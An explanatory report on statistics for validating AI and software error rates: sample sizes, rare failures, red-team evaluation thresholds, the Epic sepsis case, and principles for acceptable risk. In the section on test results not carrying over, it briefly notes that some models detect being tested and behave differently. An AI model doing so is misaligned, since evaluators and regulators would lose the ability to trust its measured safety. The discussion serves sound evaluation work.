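One error in 299 trials is an observed rate of only 0.33%, but the test no longer shows that the true rate is below 1%. Extending the test to 473 trials and passing the system if it makes no more errors gives it a second chance. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testers should therefore choose the number of trials and the permitted number of errors before they start.

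A test that permits no errors needs the fewest trials, but it fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. The same system passes a test of 2,000 trials that permits 12 errors about 79% of the time, and that test is at least as strict on a system at the limit. The longer test is fairer to the provider, but someone has to find 2,000 cases with known answers.

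### Failures too rare to test for

Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing one such system for three billion hours would take about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a single failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

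Instead of testing the finished version for so long, testers can extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers fix its bugs. This can also take too long. Butler and Finelli applied the method to data from six programs, and finding the last bug that had to be fixed before the forecast met the requirement would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing.

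They also derive a simple rule for a program that has run for some time without failing. If nobody had any evidence about it beforehand, it has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, which is far short of a billion hours.

The figures for driving are less extreme but still discouraging. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few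 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries. Driverless fleets have since recorded much of their mileage in commercial service, so that evidence arrived after release.

These results mostly concern systems that take as long to test as to use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even their one-in-a-billion requirement would take only about 1.3 years. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to an autopilot, since a computer can process a year's worth of a hospital's scans much faster than the hospital produced them. But someone also has to check whether each output is right, which can take much longer than running the program.

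Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about ordinary software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and warns that where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard that doesn't require it.

### What can supplement testing

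**Prior evidence.** Nobody starts from complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine earlier evidence with a test. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe what people believed about the failure rate beforehand. If the system then fails *x* times in *t₀* hours of testing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

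[(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]^(a + x)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this reduces to the 50:50 rule, and a single failure during the test cuts the chance of another *t₀* failure-free hours from 50% to 25%. The number *b* works like failure-free hours credited to the system before the test. Suppose a company wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. With *a* = 1, it has to set *b* at 999,000, so its conclusion would depend almost entirely on what it believed before the test.

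A good record with earlier products is one possible reason for such a belief, but a weaker one than companies might hope. If a development method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Prior evidence is more useful when the error limit is less strict. For example, a hospital that wants to show an error rate below 1% can reasonably give some weight to results from similar hospitals.

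Engineers can add redundancy by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together in only about three of every trillion runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that an input that is hard for one team is often hard for the others too.

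Testing is a poor way to find out whether failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably produce no shared failures. A company that then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. AI systems may well have the same problem, since different language models often give the same wrong answer. A second system can still catch errors, but multiplying the two error rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both will be wrong.

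Engineers also rely on design assurance, which means knowing how a system works. They review the code, analyse it and sometimes prove mathematically that it has certain properties. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute software-related accidents to incorrect or incomplete requirements. Engineers can't use design assurance for a trained AI model because they don't understand its workings in enough detail. They have to rely on testing its outputs, which Bloomfield and Rushby think delivers "very low confidence".

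The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ required of some critical subsystems. The report describes closing that gap through better training alone as essentially impossible.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simple component that checks the main system's outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Engineers can understand a simple guard thoroughly even if they can't understand the AI. For example, a guard could block any drug dose above a safe maximum, but it would not block a dose that was too low or meant for another patient. Guards work best where an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with a route through a maze.

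Designers can also avoid depending so heavily on one system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that let nobody assume safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

**Monitoring in use.** Once a system is on sale, its users produce far more cases than any test. These cases can eventually establish a low error rate, but only by exposing people to the failures. The 50:50 rule gives a rough idea of how fast to expand. If a company has no other evidence and doubles the system's total running time at each stage of a release, it has an even chance of seeing its first failure at each new stage. Monitoring also depends on somebody finding out about the errors. A patient whose cancer was missed may go to a different hospital months later, and the first hospital may never hear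 about it.

### From the cost of a wrong release to a sample size

The usual 95% confidence level is a convention, and it ignores how bad a mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to derive a standard from the costs instead. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. The calculation would work equally well for other kinds of error:

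1. The testers choose an unacceptable rate, such as harmful outputs on 1% of prompts, and an acceptable one, such as 0.5%.
2. They estimate the odds, before the test, that the model has the unacceptable rate. If both rates seem equally likely, the odds are 1.
3. They decide how much worse it would be to release an unacceptable model than to delay an acceptable one. This is the loss ratio, *L*, and a regulator might set it at 100.
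4. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if the odds that it is unacceptable are no more than 1 ÷ L. The test therefore has to multiply the starting odds by τ = 1 ÷ (L × starting odds), which is 0.01 here.
5. Each harmless response multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.005), or about 0.995. The number of clean prompts needed is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.995), which rounds up to 915.

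The simple formula requires 299 clean trials for the same 1% rate. Kaur's figure is about three times as high for two reasons. First, the regulator's costs lead to a standard of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20, which multiplies the number by about 1.5. Second, the simple formula uses only the probability of a clean run at an error rate of 1%, while Kaur compares that probability with the one at 0.5%. A model with an acceptable rate also produces some harmful outputs, so a clean run is less helpful for distinguishing the two rates, and this roughly doubles the number of prompts.

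The loss ratio affects the required number of prompts much less than the unacceptable harm rate does. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement from 915 prompts to 1,372, while lowering the unacceptable rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it about tenfold, from 915 to 9,204. People who disagree about exactly how bad a wrong release would be may therefore still agree on roughly how large a test to run, provided they agree on which harm rate is unacceptable. The requirement also depends on the starting odds. If the regulator thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model is unacceptable, 478 clean prompts are enough.

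The method assumes that the model has one of two harm rates, that responses are independent, that the testers score every response correctly, and that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Somebody also has to supply the starting odds and rate the severity of both kinds of mistake on one scale. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates in the paper are assumed. The paper is a single-author preprint, but readers can check the calculations.

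The figure of 915 measures how strong a clean result would be. It would make a poor pass mark, because a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would produce about five harmful outputs in 915 prompts and have only a 1% chance of producing none. By the same calculation, each harmful output cancels the evidence from about 139 harmless ones, so an acceptable model would need roughly 3,000 prompts, on average, to reach the regulator's standard.

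A single failure can count in a model's favour. A model with an unacceptable error rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the test is for whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all, such as instructions for a weapon, one failure that others can reproduce is very strong evidence that it can, and finding no failures is only weak evidence that it can't.

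### When a test result does not carry over

All these formulas assume that future cases will be like the test cases. Kaur points out that without an assumption like this, a test with no errors puts no limit on the error rate in use.

Test cases are often unrepresentative because people choose whatever is convenient. The accountant may have picked 20 tidy, printed invoices when half of her work involves scans of crumpled receipts. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

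Errors can also come in clusters. If a tool misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably misread that supplier's other invoices, so ten of them provide less information than invoices from ten different suppliers. A standard correction gives the effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of cases per cluster and *ρ* measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the cases all fail or succeed together. With ten invoices per supplier and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 299 trials give about as much information as 157 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for a clean run, but clustering always makes such a run less informative.

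Clusters also make it easy to lose track of what is being counted. Kaur cites a report on Claude 2, a 2023 language model from Anthropic, that found harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Readers can calculate the error rate per prompt from the published figures, but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

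Conditions also change after a test, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The National Academies report adds that AI models have difficulty detecting when a case is unlike anything in their training data, so users may get no warning when this happens.

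The system can also change. A provider may update the model behind an online service without telling users, whose old test results then apply only to the previous version. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain high confidence after one except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Users can ask the provider for a fixed version, or keep a set of test cases and rerun them after each update. Rerunning them will reveal a large deterioration but probably not a small change. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

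Finally, a model may have seen the test answers during training. A high score on a public test could reflect memory more than ability, and the model might do much worse on new questions. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets private. A user's own unpublished cases have the same advantage, as long as she doesn't submit them to a service that trains on user inputs. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and even a private test may not prevent this.

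### The Epic sepsis model

A test by one American hospital system shows how far a provider's figure can be from local results. Epic Systems, which makes patient record software for many American hospitals, also supplied them with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had reported that between 76% and 83% of the time, a patient who developed sepsis would have a higher score than one who didn't, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

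*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system. When a stay with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the stay with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

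With that many cases, chance can't explain the gap. Much of it seems to come from timing. When the researchers also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun, the figure rose to 80%, within Epic's range. Epic's figure may have been correct for what it measured, but a score that rises after doctors could already have recognised the sepsis is of little use to a hospital as a warning.

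Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients, as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Training on local data may well improve the predictions, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, which the hospital has to test on patients whose records it did not use for training.

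### What an individual, a hospital and a regulator can establish

An individual user can run a few dozen trials, which is usually enough to reject a bad tool. A tool that is wrong 20% of the time has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 trials. Showing that a tool is very good takes more trials, since even 59 without a mistake only establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Users should test cases from their own work whose answers they already know, including difficult ones, and repeat the test after major updates. They still have to check any output in which a mistake would be serious.

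A hospital can run a system on hundreds or thousands of past cases, as Michigan did, to check whether the provider's figures hold for its own patients. It can usually establish limits of around 1% for common kinds of error, but it can say much less about small groups. If only five of its past skin cancers were in patients with dark skin and the system caught all five, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group would still be 45%. Once the system is in use, the hospital can keep reviewing a random sample of outputs to check whether the error rate has changed.

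A regulator can combine records from many hospitals. If 30 hospitals each have 100 confirmed cancers and the system catches every one, the upper bound on its miss rate falls to 0.1%, provided the hospitals use the same version on similar patients. The regulator can also require providers to report failures and disclose updates, which individual users can't. When failures must be as rare as one in a billion hours, the regulator can't confirm the rate before release, but it can establish that a company followed sound design practices and added independent safeguards.

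## What makes an error rate acceptable

A test can show that a system's error rate is probably below 1%, but not whether 1% is low enough. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can judge the evidence and leave the ethical judgment to others.

### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this risk brings ethics into science itself:

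1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

People need much more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Using the usual 95% confidence level still involves an ethical judgment. A hospital that requires it from both a melanoma program and one that sends appointment reminders is treating their mistakes as equally serious, perhaps without noticing.

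Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A vet might reasonably give it to a pet monkey while a doctor refuses to give it to a child. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would make the wrong decision for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard wouldn't help, because the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

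Jeffrey's proposal suits AI systems well, since many of them calculate a probability anyway. A program could report "4% chance of melanoma" and leave the decision to the doctor and patient. But Rudner had already objected that anyone who reports a probability of 4% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 4%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view, though, and admitted that they might be fatal.

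Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more practical objection that scientists weigh errors long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, a panel of seven settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. Classing borderline growths as harmless could make dioxins look safer than they are, while classing them as cancer could lead to needless regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxins would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses caused liver damage that the pathologists could see.

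The same thing happens when pathologists label moles to test a skin cancer program. They decide which borderline moles count as melanoma, and the program's error rate depends on those decisions. A doctor who later reads that the program has an error rate of 4% can't undo them. Douglas thinks values should affect only how much evidence is enough, not what is true, so a pathologist must not judge a growth harmless because she would like it to be.

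Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that science advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to report results. For example, an adviser who reports "low risk" has decided how much risk counts as low. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a research competition in which machine-learning models did poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could lead to less effective policies, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable could waste public money on algorithms that fail the people they were meant to help.

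Jeffrey seems right that one threshold can't suit every use, and a system that reports probabilities leaves more of the decision to its users. But a provider can't give users probabilities that are free of value judgements. Rudner recommended being precise about which judgements are being made.

### A cut-off based on the costs of errors

If a doctor has a probability that she trusts, a short calculation shows when to refer a patient. Let *p* be the probability of melanoma, *C_FP* the cost of a false positive and *C_FN* the cost of a false negative. Referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and not referring has an expected cost of p·C_FN. She should refer if:

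p·C_FN ≥ (1 − p)·C_FP

which rearranges to:

p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability for flagging a lesion is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, compared with 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

The formula also works in reverse, so we can use a cut-off to calculate how much worse its designers must have considered one kind of error than the other. In the example from Earnshaw's team, DERM assigns melanoma a 5% probability and still outputs "melanoma". That makes sense only if a missed melanoma is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

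Each cost in the formula is how much worse an error is than the correct decision. For a false positive, that is how much worse it is to refer a healthy patient than to clear them. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) therefore starts from the values that a decision-maker puts on all four outcomes, including the two correct ones. One of its examples is an algorithm that helps courts decide whom to detain before trial. A false negative puts other people at risk, and a false positive locks up someone harmless. The paper adds that detaining someone who is dangerous may also violate their rights, so even a correct decision can do moral harm.

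The cut-off works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the patients given a 2% probability have the disease. Many AI systems produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) applied cost-based cut-offs to software that predicts whether an electricity grid can withstand a fault. The cut-offs reduced risk when the software was calibrated, but risk was high when it wasn't, particularly when one kind of error was much worse than the other. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where one kind of error is often much worse.

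*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) derives the different cut-off that a company needs if it worries more about one ruinous lawsuit than about its average loss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that any ratio such as 50 to 1 assumes people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Some philosophers deny that they can, but hospitals still have to choose a cut-off, and every cut-off implies some ratio.

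The ratio can even determine whether an AI is better than people. In Marsden's study the AI missed 6% of cancers, compared with 3% for doctors, but it flagged 1.4 percentage points fewer of the harmless lesions. Among 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers, the AI would miss about two more cancers than the doctors and raise about 13 fewer false alarms. It would therefore do less harm overall only if a miss were less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. (The miss rates are too uncertain for this to be more than an illustration.)

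### Six grounds for a limit

Engineers have several standard principles for setting a limit on a whole system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) takes most of them from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, and notes that each needs a benchmark. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) rightly describes "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number.

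Suppose a carmaker plans to fit an automated driving system to 100,000 cars. Each car will use it for 100 hours a year over ten years, at an average of 30 miles per hour, which adds up to 100 million hours and 3 billion miles. If people drove the same distance at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 33 people would die in crashes. Apart from that death rate, the figures in this example are invented.

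| Ground | Rule | Deaths permitted over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people | No more deaths than with human drivers | 33 |
| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB) | No more deaths than with a system already on sale, which would cause 25 | 25 |
| Positive risk balance | Fewer deaths than with people driving the latest cars, which have 40% fewer than average | Fewer than 20 |
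| Small addition to natural mortality (MEM) | Adds at most 5% to a natural death rate of 20 per 100,000 a year | 10 |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further reductions cost too much | No fixed number |
| Net benefit | Total benefits exceed total harms | Up to about 280 |

The case for requiring automated cars to be "no worse than people" is that they could then replace human drivers without increasing the number of deaths. But the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver could switch to a system that meets this standard and be in more danger than before. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) also warns that data on human driving may be a poor guide to automated cars, which may drive differently.

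GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "at least as good overall") prevents safety from getting worse when a new system replaces an old one. However, it carries over whatever risk people tolerated in the old system, and it is little help with a product that has no predecessor.

A positive risk balance means that an automated car causes fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving made influential recommendations on this standard in 2017. The justification is that a new technology should improve on the best available alternative. But a system can reduce total harm and still shift risk from one group to another, for instance if it saves 15 people in cars and kills five more cyclists.

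MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. In the example, that rate is 20 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and a system may add 5% of it, or one death per 100,000. For a driver who uses the system for 100 hours a year, this allows a risk of one in 10 million per hour, or ten deaths across the fleet if only the drivers are counted. The principle protects every individual, however large the benefits to everyone else, but it gives no weight to those benefits. It also applies to one system at a time, so twenty such systems would double the natural risk for somebody exposed to all of them.

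ALARP prevents a company from stopping at a fixed number when it could easily do better. Suppose an extra sensor would cost £500 per car, or £50 million in total, and prevent ten deaths. People could disagree about whether it is reasonable to require the sensor at £5 million per death prevented. The answer also depends on cost estimates that often come from the company itself.

The main attraction of net benefit is that it counts everything people gain or lose. If each hour freed from driving is worth £5, the system provides £500 million of benefits. If each death is valued at £2 million, those benefits would offset 250 deaths beyond the 33 that human drivers would cause. Few people would accept that, especially since many of the dead would be pedestrians or other road users who gained nothing from the system.

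These limits are hard to compare because they use different units. *Risk Management Core* (2023) mentions deaths per year, severe accidents per year and an overall balance of risks. Converting them all into deaths across a fleet required assumptions about speed and use. If the cars averaged 60 miles per hour, the limit based on human drivers would double to about 65 deaths, while the MEM limit would stay at ten.

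A regulator can combine principles. It could cap the risk to each person, require the system to be better than whatever it replaces, and still insist on any cheap improvement once those limits are met. This would avoid the worst result of each principle used alone, although somebody would still have to choose the numbers.

### The record of mature car systems

Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), a preview of a conference talk from the German research organisation, argues that four principles for setting acceptable risk (MEM, GAMAB, ALARP and positive risk balance) all conflict with the field record of mature, safety-critical car systems. A limit based on these principles can look extremely strict to one driver and still mean that a carmaker should expect accidents across its fleet. For example, if the limit is one death per billion hours and 100,000 cars each use a system for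 1,000 hours, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one. With a million cars, the chance rises to 63%.

Fraunhofer proposes a standard called "effectively no fleet incidents", or ENFLI, under which a critical event should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. Keeping the chance of such an event below 1% for the 100,000 cars would require a rate of about one event per 10 billion hours, and a fleet ten times as large would need a rate ten times lower. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a similar requirement from aviation, that some failures must not be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

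ENFLI's preferred measure is the number of safety goal violations, not deaths, with each violation weighted by how dangerous it is. One option is to base the weights on the car industry's four safety levels, with each level counting a tenth as much as the one above it. The weights usually depend on expert judgement, and Fraunhofer accepts that the method may not be usable where experts can't make a reasonable one.

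The criticism is a useful reminder that an hourly rate means little until it is multiplied by the hours of use. But the preview gives no field statistics, so readers can't see how large the conflict is. It is also unclear that an automated driver should have to match a mature component such as a braking system. A driving system that caused five deaths where people would have caused 33 would fail ENFLI badly, yet 28 more people would die if it were kept off the road. Testing also couldn't confirm a rate as low as ENFLI requires.

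### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

Even after people agree on a principle, they have to decide what to measure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, whose paper examines the European Union's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy, identify four choices:

1. which metrics to use
2. how to balance them
3. how to measure them
4. where to set the acceptance threshold.

All four choices affect which errors and which people count most, even though they can look like technical details. If accuracy is the metric, for instance, a missed melanoma and a false alarm count as equally bad.

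Balancing the metrics is harder than it sounds. Developers often combine precision (*P*) and sensitivity (*R*) into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²)·P·R ÷ (β²·P + R)

A higher *β* gives more weight to sensitivity, but the weight is not proportional to *β*. The table below compares two hypothetical programs on 1,000 urgently referred patients, 60 of whom have cancer. In the last row, a missed cancer counts as much as 50 false alarms.

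| | Program A: catches 95%, clears 90% of the healthy | Program B: catches 80%, clears 97% of the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 3 | 12 |
| False alarms | 94 | 28 |
| F-score, β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| F-score, β = 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Total harm, in false alarms | 244 | 628 |

A developer who set *β* at 2 to prioritize catching cancers would still choose program B, which misses four times as many cancers. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, program B does more than twice as much harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting each metric separately makes such trade-offs easier to see, though someone then has to set a threshold for each one.

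Measuring an error rate involves choosing whom to test the system on. A developer might balance the test cases by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, but still include very few black women, so the results would show little about how well the system works for them. When patients have several photographs each, dividing the data by patient instead of by photograph gives a better idea of how well the system will work for new patients, but makes it harder to balance the types of image.

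If the threshold is based on human performance, whoever sets it must decide whether the system has to beat the average person or the best one, and whether it has to do so on every metric or just one. They must also decide whether the limit applies to the estimated error rate or to its upper confidence bound. With a limit of 10% on missed cancers, the AI in Marsden's study would pass on its estimated rate but fail on its upper bound.

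Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can work for every high-risk use, and they want providers to document the reasons for their choices. Auditors could then question those choices, but documentation wouldn't ensure good ones, since a company can carefully document a limit chosen for its own benefit.

### How the system's role changes the limit

The acceptable error rate also depends on what the system does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists give high-risk patients a yearly check-up, while everyone else sees a family doctor and gets a referral if a mole looks suspicious. An AI that replaced the dermatologists would have to outperform them. One that only supplemented visits to the family doctor might be useful even if it were less accurate than a dermatologist, because those patients don't routinely see one now.

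The miss rates from Marsden's study, 6% for the AI and 3% for doctors, show how much the role matters:

- As a replacement for the doctors, the AI would double the number of missed cancers.
- As an assistant, with a referral whenever either the doctor or the AI flags a lesion, it would reduce misses to about 0.2% if their errors were independent. The share of harmless lesions flagged would rise from 28% to 47%. Their errors probably aren't independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.
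- As triage that only decides who sees a dermatologist first, it would delay 6% of cancers without leaving them undiagnosed, as long as everyone is eventually seen.

A 6% miss rate could therefore be unacceptable in a replacement, helpful in an assistant and tolerable in triage. Which of these applies depends on how the system is used, not what it is called. NICE's guidance describes DERM as assessing and triaging skin lesions, but if a hospital discharges patients because DERM gave them the all-clear, the program has replaced the dermatologist for those patients and should have to meet the stricter limit for replacements.

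Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention reasons to require an AI to perform better than the procedure it replaces, such as the difficulty of contesting the AI's decisions. If the AI does something entirely new, there is no existing procedure to compare it with, so people have to decide directly whether the possible harms are acceptable.

### What agreement with people proves

Some tasks have no known answers to test against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replaced one of the two people who normally score each bid for a government contract. The paper presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

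Nobody knows the "correct" score for a bid, so Lee and colleagues compared how consistent the reviewers were. Across 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 2.8% between the AI and a person and 3.0% between two people, both below the 5% limit. Lee's team concludes that the government can safely adopt the system.

This is reasonable evidence that the AI reviewer is about as consistent with a person as another person would be. It is much weaker evidence that the scores are right. Suppose the reviewers only had to accept or reject each bid, and two people disagreed on 3% of them. Each could still be wrong about 10% of the bids if both were wrong about the same 8.5%. Their disagreements would reveal only the mistakes that one of them made and the other didn't. If both the AI and the person favoured well-written bids from large companies, they would agree very often and treat small companies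 unfairly.

The measure could even penalise a better reviewer, because an AI that noticed problems people usually miss would disagree with them more often and might exceed the 5% limit.

The 5% limit is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe it as a margin for the difference between the two arrangements, but they compare it with the 2.8% itself. A 5% margin on the difference would permit an inconsistency of up to 8%, well over twice the human figure, while a cap on the inconsistency would permit up to 5%. They leave out an ethical argument because procurement policy already accepts review by two people. That policy justifies comparing the AI with human reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 5%.

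The apparent advantage of 0.2 percentage points is far too small to be meaningful with 200 bids. The inconsistency rate must be some kind of average, since 2.8% of 200 is not a whole number. But if it were a simple count, 3% would be six bids, and the upper confidence bound for six out of 200 is 5.8%, which is above the limit. The bids were also synthetic, and real companies might learn to write bids that appeal to an AI reviewer.

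The government could learn more by inserting faults whose correct treatment is known, such as a missing certificate or a price that doesn't add up, and counting how often each pair of reviewers catches them. It could also give more weight to the faults that would do the most harm if the contract went ahead.

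## Whether AI should be allowed fewer errors than people

When a hospital in Copenhagen began using an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the program misread the first patient's X-ray. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how sceptical this one mistake made the team that had introduced the program, even after almost a year of planning.

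The program had been wrong about 13% of the time in an earlier test, so its misreading of the first patient's X-ray shouldn't have come as a shock. Human readers had error rates of 10% to 14% on a similar task. Some of these errors may only be disagreements, since experts can draw different conclusions from the same X-ray.

The team then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rates they would accept from people and from AI when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. On average, they would accept 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. The program exceeded both limits. Some human readers would also have exceeded the limit for people, so the staff may not have known how often people get this diagnosis wrong.

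Everyone in this informal poll answered on a phone app, with the question about people first. The audience included secretaries and administrators, and nobody recorded who gave which answer. The results cover 44 people, because the team excluded one who would have accepted 30% errors from people and 80% from AI. Including that person changes the average acceptable error rates to 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the difference would then no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

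### What doctors and patients say

Larger surveys of doctors also found high expectations. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) surveyed 632 eye doctors, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand. About 64% thought AI should have to outperform the average specialist when it screens for disease, and 80% thought so when it helps a specialist make a diagnosis. This is a stricter standard than people face, since hospitals employ many specialists who are below average.

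The doctors' stricter standard for an assistant is odd, because an assistant can be useful even if it is less accurate than the specialist. Perhaps they worried about being misled, or saw no point in taking advice from something worse than themselves. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 122 Australian dermatologists. 52% wanted AI that helps dermatologists with diagnosis to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, while 38% wanted this of AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma.

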